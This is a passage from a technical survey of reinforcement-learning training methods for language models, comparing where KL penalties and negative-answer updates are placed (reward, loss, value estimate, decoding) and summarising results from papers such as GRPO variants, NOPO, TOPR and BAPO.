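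The proof fails if only the actor has the penalty, the version that Wu and colleagues call policy regularisation. The critic then averages Q-values under a policy that depends on those same Q-values. Suppose α is 0.1, the reference policy gives two actions equal probability, and their Q-values are 0.24 apart. The actor picks the better action 92 per cent of the time. If the higher Q-value rises by 0.01 and the lower one falls by 0.01, the average rises by 0.012, partly because the actor picks the better action more often. Multiplying by γ = 0.9 leaves a difference of about 0.011, which is larger than the original difference of 0.01.

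Such training may still converge, but the usual proof no longer covers it. In practice the loss in performance seems small, since ReBRAC did almost as well without its critic penalty. Reference resets also move the optimum, so with enough of them ideal training would drift all the way to the answer the proxy scores highest.

These arguments also assume that the learner stores every value separately. A network shares parameters between states, so correcting one value changes others. For example, a model with one parameter w might estimate the value of one state as w and the next as 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero, and the dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If each update fits the target exactly, it multiplies w by 1.8. A fixed penalty in the reward shifts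 the target but doesn't change the factor of 1.8. Data on what follows the second state would pull w back toward zero, so coverage can affect whether training converges as well as how good the result is.

### Two gradients from one penalty

Language-model training with GRPO avoids this danger because it has no critic and does not bootstrap. Its main difficulty is whether the updates optimise the stated objective. Following the exact gradient of the KL-penalised objective leads to the tilted reference policy. But the KL divergence is an average over every possible response, which is too many to compute, so programmers estimate it from sampled responses.

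Researchers call the two common estimates K1 and K3:

- K1 = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))
- K3 = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1

Both average exactly to the KL divergence over the policy's own responses. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually less noisy. The example with three answers shows how differently they treat individual answers. The policy here is the ideal one for β = 0.1:

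| Answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.12 | −1.60 | 2.36 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.30 | 3.40 | 2.43 |

Both columns average 1.05 when weighted by the policy's probabilities. But K1 is negative for A, which the policy now gives less often than the reference policy did, while K3 is large for both A and C.

To see what training does with these numbers, write the divergence as Σ π(y) · k(y), where k is either estimate. The policy appears both in π(y) and inside k(y), so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π,

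∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

The first term tracks how the estimate for a given response changes. The second tracks how the mix of sampled responses changes.

Where the estimate appears in the code determines which term the learner gets. If programmers subtract β · k from the reward, the policy-gradient algorithm treats it as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π, which gives only the second term. If they add β · k to the loss, automatic differentiation gives only the first term, because it cannot differentiate through the sampling step.

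For K1, ∇k is ∇log π, and its average is Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The second term is therefore the whole gradient, so K1 belongs in the reward. In the loss, K1 adds noise to the gradient without changing its average.

For K3, the first term averages to −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. The second term has to make up the difference. For a single decision, the four combinations are:

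| Estimate | Position | Average gradient of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended |
| K1 | Loss | 0 |
| K3 | Reward | ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
| K3 | Loss | ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

Putting K3 in the reward is the worst of these. In the example, it penalizes the policy for giving A, although the policy already gives A too rarely, and so lowers A's probability further. The ratio π_ref/π then grows, and the penalty grows with it. The objective that these updates maximize increases without limit as A's probability approaches zero, so it has no maximum.

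K3 in the loss, which DeepSeek's GRPO made popular, does pull the policy back towards the reference policy, but it leads to a different optimum. As Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show, training settles at

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.2 in the example, this policy gives C 51 per cent of the time and earns a true reward of 0.35. The intended penalty gives C 7 per cent of the time and earns 0.59. The swapped divergence mainly punishes neglect of answers that the reference policy gives often, so inflating a rare answer is cheap. Much of the gap comes from using the same β for both, and at their best settings the two earn 0.581 and 0.593.

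Tang and Munos confirmed the different end point in small problems with 100 actions. They also found that differentiating K1 let the policy drift away from the reference. With language models, the effect of putting K3 in the loss depended on how far the policy was from its reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave much the same reward for a given KL divergence. The policy stayed close to its starting point, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy began far from its reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

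Handling each token separately in the loss causes a further error. An early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore how much KL divergence the rest of the response will add. A token-by-token loss omits this effect, much as an actor-only penalty leaves later penalties out of the value of earlier decisions. The correct weight for a token includes the log-ratios of all the tokens after it, and including them made the divergence fall faster in the imitation experiment. For K3, the token-by-token version isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, so it is hard to say what long training with it would converge to.

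### Four configurations in practice

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, and used a program to check the answers. For each update, the current policy generated five responses per prompt, and the algorithm compared each response's reward with the average of the other four.

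Putting K1 in the loss should have the same effect as using no penalty. It did on Qwen at β = 0.05, but training became unstable at β = 1. On Llama, training was unstable at every β tested except 0.1. This irregular pattern is better explained by noise than by a steady pull in the wrong direction. Putting K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse on both models at every β tested.

The other two combinations trained stably. Shah and colleagues compared them on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, averaging 32 answers per question over three training seeds. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss throughout. These are its average relative gains, at β = 0.05 for Qwen:

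| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The result goes in the same direction for both models, but they gained in opposite places, so the study gives little basis for predicting where another model would benefit. It is also unclear why K1 does better. K3 in the loss kept the swapped divergence lower, as the theory predicts, and K1 in the reward made the policy's answers less varied, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that neither observation explains the difference in accuracy.

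A further test supports the idea that a correct gradient matters. Using the same estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient is correct for K3 too. On Qwen at β = 0.1, every configuration with a correct gradient outperformed K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in both places did best on the science questions.

Even a correct KL penalty can be unhelpful. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy in both stable configurations. Among the runs that trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the one without a KL penalty did best.

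The results changed when the responses came from an earlier version of the policy, as often happens in large training runs that generate responses and update the model in parallel. Shah and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with lags of 5, 10 and 20 updates and β = 0.005. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty. The other two combinations were again unstable. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at a lag of 10, and K1 in the reward again gave the higher scores. None of the four gradients is unbiased when the data lag behind, so unbiasedness cannot fully explain the stability.

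### Noise and normalisation

The case against putting the KL term in the reward rests on noise. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, a method for training models that reason about text and images, compare the spread of the advantages with and without it. Let S be the task reward of a response, K its estimated KL divergence, κ the weight on K and N the number of responses per prompt. Moving the penalty into the reward changes the variance of the advantages by

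(1 − 1/N) · (κ² · Var(K) − 2κ · Cov(S, K))

If the reward and the divergence K are uncorrelated, the covariance term is zero and the variance must rise. When half the responses are correct, the task reward has a variance of 0.25. If K has a standard deviation of 1, a weight of 0.1 raises the total variance by 4 per cent, and a weight of 0.5 doubles it. Chen and colleagues therefore use the KL term only in the loss.

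The algebra in *ARES* is correct, but it compares the noise in two gradients that move training toward different policies. Drawing more responses reduces the noise but not the bias. In the small problems that Tang and Munos studied, training with the correct gradient ended closer to the intended optimum as the number of samples grew, while training with K3 in the loss stopped improving. The argument in *ARES* is also purely theoretical, with no measurement of how large the extra variance is during training.

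GRPO adds a complication that the formula leaves out, because it divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show what this does to the objective. If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, the average GRPO gradient is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 · arcsin √p)

When the reward is divided by its standard deviation, its contribution to the gradient is 2∇p if the policy solves half its attempts and about 10∇p if it solves 99 per cent of them. If the reward already includes the KL penalty, the division rescales the penalty too, and β no longer sets the intended balance between reward and penalty.

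Suppose, as an extreme case, that all four responses to a prompt are correct and their estimated KL divergences are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from this group. With the penalty in the reward, the responses differ only in their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are the same whether β is 0.001 or 1, so the penalty acts at full strength on prompts where the responses would otherwise all earn the same reward.

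Yao and colleagues report that GRPO with the KL term in the reward collapsed on all three models they trained, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. Shah's team recommend putting the term there, but they used the leave-one-out comparison and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, both of which skip the division. This is probably why the two findings seem to conflict. Running K1 in the reward on one model with and without the division would be the most direct test.

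Yao and colleagues propose a remedy that fits this explanation. They calculate the advantage from the task reward alone, divide as usual, and only then subtract β times the sum of K1 over the current and later tokens. This keeps the gradient that made K1 in the reward work, but the division no longer affects it. With 16 attempts per problem, the largest model solved 63.9 per cent of a set of competition problems from 2024, compared with 51.3 per cent with the usual KL loss and 53.1 per cent without a penalty. Results for the smaller models were mixed. On the 2025 problems, the model with 4 billion parameters did better with the KL loss (50.9 per cent) than with the remedy (42.2 per cent).

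### GRPO without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, so it is surprising that Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, found that GRPO barely learned without one. The task was to write a sequence of binary tokens in reverse, with a reward only if the entire output was correct. A two-layer transformer learned it from scratch, with eight attempts per prompt. The table gives the percentage of wrong outputs at the end of training:

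| Sequence length | GRPO with KL | GRPO without KL | Target Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 30.0 | over 95 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 50.4 | over 95 | 7.4 |

In this experiment, Kaddour penalised KL divergence from the policy that had produced the current batch, with β = 0.04, rather than from the usual fixed reference. A model that starts from random parameters has no earlier behaviour worth preserving. Training reused each batch for several updates, and the penalty kept those updates from moving the model too far from the policy whose outputs had been scored, as PPO's clipping does.

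Kaddour also found that skipping groups in which every attempt earns the same reward raised GRPO's error from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent in a test with 32 attempts per prompt. These groups have zero advantages, but they still contribute a KL term. Once other groups have moved the policy, this term pulls it back towards the version that generated the batch.

Kaddour's Target Policy Optimization builds this restraint into the objective. It multiplies each sampled answer's old probability by the exponential of its standardised reward, rescales the results to sum to 1, and trains the policy to match them. The gradient is the difference between the current and target probabilities, so it is zero when the two are equal. In a diagnostic run, the method's gradient fell almost to zero once the policy had solved the task, while GRPO's gradient stayed large even after its error had levelled off at 12.7 per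 cent.

The experimental results conflict less than the papers' headline claims suggest. Training without a KL penalty worked well when a capable pretrained model generated fresh responses, but it failed in several cases where the policy had changed since the responses were generated, either because generation ran in parallel with training or because a batch was reused. A KL term stabilized training in both settings, although one team measured distance from a fixed model and the other from a recent snapshot. A team that drops the fixed reference should therefore still limit how far each batch can move the policy. A program scored the answers in nearly all of these tests, so we can learn little from them about whether a stable optimum is a good one when the reward comes from a learned model.

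### What the proofs cover

The guarantees for the four placements rest on different kinds of coverage, and neural networks weaken each of them in a different way:

| Placement | What the proof guarantees | Coverage condition | What neural networks break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: fixed penalty | Bellman updates settle at the optimum of the penalised reward | None for settling; a good result requires a good policy that stays where uncertainty is small | Fitting one value can enlarge errors in others |
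| Reward: PET | Best-of-n on the PET reward nearly matches best-of-n on any other reward | Preference data cover the policy under comparison | PPO moves far outside the best-of-n policies in the proof |
| Value estimate: pessimistic value iteration | The shortfall is at most twice the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path | Data cover the optimal policy | No formula supplies a valid margin of error |
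| Value estimate: faster learning from bad surprises | With a table of values, updates settle at or below the average return | The learner keeps visiting every state and action | Noise in the targets lowers the values further |
| Policy regulariser: KL penalty | The exact gradient leads to the tilted reference policy | The reference policy gives good answers some probability | Sampled gradients are noisy, and a misplaced estimate changes the optimum |
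| Policy regulariser: χPO | The policy nearly matches any covered policy, with a gap of order 1/√n | Preference data cover that policy | Extra passes over the data can still lower quality |
| Decoding: InferenceTimePessimism | The shortfall matches the limit for any rule, up to a constant, for every large enough N | A small coverage coefficient for the good policy | The right β depends on a reward-model error that the designer must estimate |

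## How fast each placement learns from bad outcomes

A convergence proof shows where training ends up, but not how long a learner keeps repeating a mistake after seeing evidence against it. On a real robot or in a hospital, that delay could matter more than the end point. Faster learning also has a drawback, because a learner that reacts strongly to bad outcomes does so even when they are due to chance.

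### Larger losses or a faster response

A designer can make a value learner more sensitive to bad outcomes by multiplying losses in the reward. The alternative is to leave the reward alone and use a larger learning rate whenever an outcome is worse than the learner predicted, which places the caution in the value estimate. Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a rule of this second kind in 2002. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, restate it and generalise it. The learner first computes its surprise,

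δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The learner moves its estimate by α(1 − κ)δ if the surprise δ is good and by α(1 + κ)δ if it is bad. A κ between 0 and 1 makes the learner cautious.

Suppose a single action ends the task and earns +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 otherwise. A learner with α = 0.25 and κ = 0.6 uses a learning rate of 0.1 when the reward is above its estimate and 0.4 when it is below. At an estimate V, the average upward push is 0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − V) and the average downward push is 0.2 × 0.4 × (V + 1). These are equal at V = 0, so the estimate settles around 0, although the average reward is 0.6. A second learner, which multiplies losses by 4 and always uses a rate of 0.1, also settles around 0, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Both estimates keep fluctuating, with standard deviations of 0.38 for the first learner and 0.46 for the second.

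Now suppose that the environment changes and every reward is −1. Starting from 0, the estimates fall as follows:

| Bad outcomes in a row | Larger rate for bad surprises | Losses multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| 5 | −0.92 | −1.64 |
| 10 | −0.99 | −2.61 |
| Eventually | −1 | −4 |

Multiplying losses lowers the estimate at least as quickly, but it overshoots, since no outcome is worse than −1. This slows recovery when rewards return to +1. Both estimates then close a tenth of the remaining gap at each update, so the estimate starting at −1 rises above 0 after 7 updates, while the one starting at −4 needs 16. Both figures assume that the learner keeps taking the action. A learner that avoids actions with negative values would never see the improvement unless it explored.

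### What the faster response converges to

The first learner's estimate settles around an expectile of the reward. For a random reward U, this is the number v at which

E[max(U − v, 0)] = (1 + β) · E[max(v − U, 0)]

The left side is the average amount by which the reward exceeds v, and the right side is the average shortfall multiplied by 1 + β. (This β measures aversion to disappointment and is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With β = 0 the expectile is the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the worst possible outcome. In the example, bad surprises have four times the learning rate of good ones, so β is 3. At v = 0 the average excess is 0.8 and the average shortfall is 0.2, so both sides equal 0.8.

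Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that the estimate converges to the expectile with probability 1. This requires bounded, independent rewards and shrinking learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They also prove that an expectile is the lowest average an adversary could produce by multiplying the odds of any one set of outcomes by 1 + β. Here the odds of a loss go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the learner treats a 20 per cent risk as 50 per cent. More data will not change this, because it reflects aversion to losses rather than uncertainty.

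For tasks with many steps, Shen and colleagues prove that Q-learning converges when it applies any increasing function to the surprise, as long as the function's slope stays between two positive limits. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rates must again shrink.

Shrinking rates are a problem when a designer wants the learner to respond quickly. With rates of 1/t, the thousandth outcome moves the estimate by only a thousandth of the difference between the two, so a learner with long experience would adjust very slowly to a change in its environment. Constant rates keep the learner responsive but cause the fluctuations described above.

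### Longer tasks

In a task with several steps, the two rules no longer start out level. Suppose that three decisions in a row lead to the reward, that there is no discounting, and that all values start at 0. Every attempt now ends in −1. With one-step Bellman updates, the bad news travels back by one decision per attempt, and the value of the first decision changes like this:

| Failed attempts | Larger rate for bad surprises | Losses multiplied by 4 |
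|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.064 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| 10 | −0.83 | −0.28 |

The multiplier acts only where the loss occurs. Estimates for earlier decisions then adjust at the ordinary learning rate of 0.1, whereas the other learner applies its rate of 0.4 at every decision. This is the best argument for placing the asymmetry in the value estimate when speed matters, although that learner will still overshoot in the end.

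The effect of multiplying losses also depends on where the designer sets zero. If every reward in the single-step example rises by 1, the outcomes become 2 and 0, and neither is a loss. The second learner's estimate then becomes the plain average, 1.6, while the first learner's estimate rises by 1 and stays as cautious as before.

The larger rate responds to noise in the learner's targets the same way it responds to real risk. Suppose the true value is 0 and the targets are equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. With a rate of 0.1 for targets above the estimate and 0.4 for targets below it, the estimate settles at −0.6. A neural network's targets are always somewhat noisy, so this rule would lower values most where the critic is least stable. That might be useful when the noise reflects a lack of data, but otherwise it is only a bias.

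There is little direct evidence on which rule works better. Shen and colleagues compared them as models of human behaviour, using 30 people who each played 80 rounds of an investment game. Applying a curved function to the surprise explained the players' choices much better than applying one to the reward. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the first improved on ordinary Q-learning by 500 points and the second by 23. But a good model of how people learn isn't necessarily a good design for a machine. In the fitted model, most players were cautious about good surprises and risk-seeking about bad ones, a pattern that a safety engineer would be unlikely to choose.

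*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) multiplied a trading program's losses by factors of up to 3. Factors of 1.5 and 2 brought no consistent gain, and larger ones did worse. However, the prices followed a simulated random walk, in which no strategy can profit on average, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

### Where the probability goes

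Most language-model training has no value estimate to adjust, so a wrong answer has to act on the policy directly. The policy gives each answer a score z, called a logit, and a probability π proportional to exp(z). Suppose a check marks answer j as wrong and training lowers π_j. The gradient of −π_j pushes the logits by

- −π_j · (1 − π_j) for the wrong answer
- +π_j · π_k for every other answer k

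*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expressions for single tokens. Both lines contain the factor π_j, which is how often the policy draws answer j. So each time the policy draws j, that wrong answer's logit falls in proportion to 1 − π_j, and every other answer's logit rises in proportion to that answer's own probability.

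This makes rare errors slow to correct. In the example with three answers, suppose the check catches the bad answer C. With a step size of 0.1, one draw of C cuts its probability by about 14 per cent, so five draws roughly halve it. But C comes up only once in a hundred answers under the reference policy, and less often as training proceeds. The first halving therefore takes about 700 answers, and each later halving takes twice as long as the one before. A larger step size speeds this up but also magnifies every other update.

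GRPO partly compensates because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, compared with −1 when half the group is wrong. But this helps only when C appears, and 92 per cent of groups of eight would not contain it.

The freed probability can go to an answer other than the best alternative. The same draw of C raises A from 0.600 to 0.606 and lowers B from 0.390 to 0.386, although B is the better answer. A's logit rises most because A was already the most likely answer, so penalising a rare answer can concentrate probability further. Penalising a common answer spreads probability out. If A is the wrong answer instead, one draw lowers it from 0.60 to 0.58, and B gets nearly all of the difference.

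A designer can avoid some of the wait for bad outcomes by producing errors on purpose. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write wrong but convincing solutions, then used them as the rejected answers in DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning improved by about 2 per cent on average across seven benchmarks. Of the kinds of wrong answers they compared, only the plausible ones beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models tested. That seems reasonable, since a model that rarely makes obvious mistakes has little to learn from more of them.

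### Learning from wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues tested how far wrong answers alone can take a model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and updated it on only the correct attempts, only the wrong ones, or both. They measured the share of problems that the model solved at least once in a given number of attempts:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
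|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct attempts at a weight of 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, training on wrong attempts alone improved first-attempt accuracy nearly as much as GRPO did, without GRPO's loss at 256 attempts. Training on correct attempts alone made the model repeat solutions it had already found. The differences on AIME 2025 are smaller than they look because the competition has only 30 problems. At 256 attempts, the gap between GRPO and training on wrong attempts alone is one problem.

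Penalising an entire wrong solution does not damage the model's grammar or arithmetic, even though most of the solution's tokens are fine. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the factor 1 − π, which scales the update for each token, where π is the probability the model gives that token. A token with probability 0.999 receives only a thousandth of the full update, while a token at a real choice point receives much more. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

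Such training depends on the model already having better alternatives, because a wrong answer doesn't show what the right one is. The results for the study's second model, Qwen3-4B, fit this account. The model can reason at length in one mode and answer directly in another, and the team trained it in the direct mode. Training on wrong attempts alone raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0 per cent, close to the 94.5 per cent it already achieved in its reasoning mode. Training on correct attempts alone did not improve its accuracy.

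Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three kinds of model, and the result did not carry over well. On a model specialised in mathematics, training on only correct or only wrong attempts improved the training reward, but using both worked better. On a model that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, either kind alone made its reasoning worse. When a general base model was trained only on wrong attempts, its reward fluctuated without steady progress and its output eventually degenerated into garbled characters. Trained only on correct attempts, the base model learned to guess answers without working them out.

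Given the redistribution formula, we would expect the base model to fail. If many of a model's likely continuations are poor, lowering the probability of one mostly raises the probability of others that are no better. Penalizing wrong answers therefore improves a model quickly if it is already competent at the task, but unreliably otherwise.

Most designers will want to train on both correct and wrong answers and adjust the balance between them. Under GRPO, the weights have to go on the advantages rather than the reward. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the normalisation within each group gives the same advantages whether a wrong answer earns −1 or −4. When Tang and colleagues weighted the advantages for the mathematics model, it performed best on validation problems with half as much weight on correct answers as on wrong ones. Giving wrong answers even more relative weight kept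 the answers varied, but the training reward rose more slowly.

### Checks that can only reject

Wrong answers are especially valuable when the designer can trust a rejection more than an acceptance. A program that fails a unit test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain errors. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how lopsided such checks are, using answers from Qwen3-4B:

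| Benchmark | Check | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Format and constraints | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model's own review | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Every rejected answer in the first three rows was wrong, as were 95.8 per cent of those in the last row. An ordinary reward of 1 for passing would thus have reinforced many wrong answers, and on two of the benchmarks it would have reinforced more wrong answers than right ones.

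Their method, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), never reinforces an accepted answer. It lowers the probability of rejected ones, with two brakes. The first compares the current policy with the reference policy. If x is the ratio of the rejected answer's current probability to its reference probability, the strength of the push is

2 · x^β / (1 + x^β)

The first brake's multiplier equals 1 when the answer is as likely as it was under the reference policy. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely. The second brake multiplies the update by the share of the group that passed the check. If 4 answers out of 16 pass, the updates have a quarter of their full strength, and if none pass, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This slows learning on the hardest problems, where the model fails most, because the probability taken from failed answers there would not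 shift to sensible ones.

Across five benchmarks, NOPO raised the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within 16 attempts from 46.9 to 52.9 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 48.9 per cent. Results for an 8-billion-parameter model were similar. GRPO did better in only one of the ten comparisons, the larger model on OlympiadBench. There the check rejected only 9 per cent of wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from.

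The number of attempts makes a great difference to how good this looks:

| Method | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% |

Despite its flawed reward, GRPO is much better for someone who samples one program and uses it. NOPO's advantage appears when many programs are sampled, and benefiting from it requires some way to recognise the correct program among 512. NOPO's users lack this, because the method is meant for tasks without a complete check. The public tests would still rule out many of the programs, though, and might leave few enough for a person to inspect. NOPO would also suit a model that will later be trained with a better check, since that training can only reinforce answers the model still gives.

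### Wrong answers that have gone stale

Learning from bad outcomes works best when the current policy has just produced the answers. Once an error becomes rare, it rarely appears in a fresh batch, so training does less to suppress it. An old batch still contains the error, and every pass over that batch lowers the error's probability again, however unlikely it has already become.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why this can ruin a model. Let μ be the earlier policy that produced the batch, and let rewards be +1 or −1. Using REINFORCE on the old answers without any correction then maximises

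Σ over right answers of μ(y) · log π(y) − Σ over wrong answers of μ(y) · log π(y)

The first sum has a ceiling because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the second part grows without limit as the probability of any wrong answer approaches zero. Training can therefore always score higher by making an answer the model already almost never gives even less likely. On fresh data, each halving of a rare error's probability takes twice as long as the last, but on stale data each takes about the same number of passes, and the halvings never stop. Because all answers share the network's parameters, this also damages good answers.

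Their method, TOPR, multiplies the update for each wrong answer by

min(π(y) / μ(y), 1)

A wrong answer that has become a tenth as likely as it was gets a tenth of the weight, so its influence fades as it would with fresh data. Right answers keep their full weight even if the model has become unlikely to give them, so training can recover them quickly. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has an upper bound, but only because the weight on wrong answers can fall to zero.

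Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) compares training methods on Llama 3 8B, using a fixed set of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems and no KL penalty. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end its outputs were overwhelmingly malformed. PPO soon stopped improving because its clipping halts updates once the policy has moved a short distance. TOPR continued to improve. Its cap of 1 on importance ratios made little difference under the default settings, where another safeguard limited the size of every update. With that safeguard loosened and 60 per cent of the answers wrong, training without the cap made the model worse, while TOPR still improved it.

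Another remedy changes the baseline that REINFORCE subtracts from every reward. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline of −0.5, right answers have a weight of 1.5 and wrong ones a weight of 0.5. The baseline doesn't affect the average update on fresh data, but on stale data a negative baseline favours right answers and also pulls the policy towards the one that produced the batch. Asymmetric REINFORCE uses this effect by setting the baseline below the average reward. Le Roux and colleagues object that it gains stability by discarding information. Guaranteeing stability in general would require lowering the baseline to −1, which gives wrong answers no weight.

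TOPR's results suggest that discarding wrong answers would waste a lot of useful training data. Once TOPR's weights had made wrong answers safe to train on, accuracy was highest when right answers made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the effective training set. One experiment kept just one right answer per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems reached 79.6 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent with answers drawn at random. The same method helped less on harder problems at first, because the model had few right answers to discard.

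*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) limits the influence of stale wrong answers through PPO's clipping range instead. In its experiments, training with GRPO became less stable as the data got older. Tokens from wrong answers also dominated the updates, partly because models write longer responses to questions they find difficult. The usual limits are 20 per cent up or down. Raising the upper limit, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens from right answers increase more, improved performance. Lowering the lower limit allowed more punishment of unlikely tokens from wrong answers, which reduced both performance and variety.

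At every update, BAPO raises both limits in small steps until tokens from right answers contribute at least a set share of the total. Raising the lower limit excludes tokens whose probability has already dropped, so they receive no further punishment from that batch. This slows unlearning. A tenfold reduction in an error's probability takes 11 batches if each batch can lower it by 20 per cent, and 22 if the limit is 10 per cent. The team still reports faster and steadier improvement overall than with fixed limits, at every age of data they tested. Presumably the added stability makes up for the slower unlearning on each batch.

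### When heavier penalties prevent a collapse

These remedies all limit the influence of wrong answers, but in *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that giving wrong answers more weight can prevent a collapse. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer open-ended medical questions. No program can mark such answers right or wrong, so they treated any answer that scored below its group's average as a negative example. The answers quickly became short and uniform when negative examples had at most a fifth of the weight of positive ones. When negative examples had five times the weight, the answers stayed varied and the reward was the highest of any setting, although it fluctuated considerably late in training. Two separate searches found that the best results came from weighting negative examples about five times as heavily as positive ones.

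The evidence for that ratio is weaker than the agreement suggests. Zeng and colleagues compared the settings by word overlap with a reference answer and by a relevance score, both of which were also part of the training reward. They did not report how a language-model judge rated the reasoning under each ratio, and more varied answers may not be better medical advice. In an earlier test on one of the two datasets, the same judge gave 0.78 to a model trained only on positive examples and 0.54 to one trained only on negative examples.

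The conflict with BAPO is mostly about which wrong tokens the training punishes and what kind of collapse follows. Zeng and colleagues prevented the loss of variety that happens when training keeps reinforcing a few successful answers, whereas stale negatives can lead to runaway updates. Xi and colleagues also saw variety fall. They mainly blamed the fixed clipping range, which keeps many unlikely tokens from right answers out of the update, but also the heavy punishment of unlikely tokens from wrong answers. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the weights of individual tokens in wrong answers. Extra punishment increased variety when the token was likely and reduced it when the token was unlikely, just as penalising C strengthened A in the example with three answers. A heavy weight on negative examples is therefore safest when the answers are fresh and the errors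 are common.

### One common error at four placements

Suppose a model gives answer A 60 per cent of the time, and a new check shows that A is wrong and B is right.

Changing the selection score works immediately. With best-of-6, the user sees A only if all six draws are A, which happens 4.7 per cent of the time. Users stop seeing a rare error just as quickly, provided the check detects it. But the model itself has not changed, so it still produces A in 60 per cent of its draws, and the error returns in full if someone samples without the selection rule.

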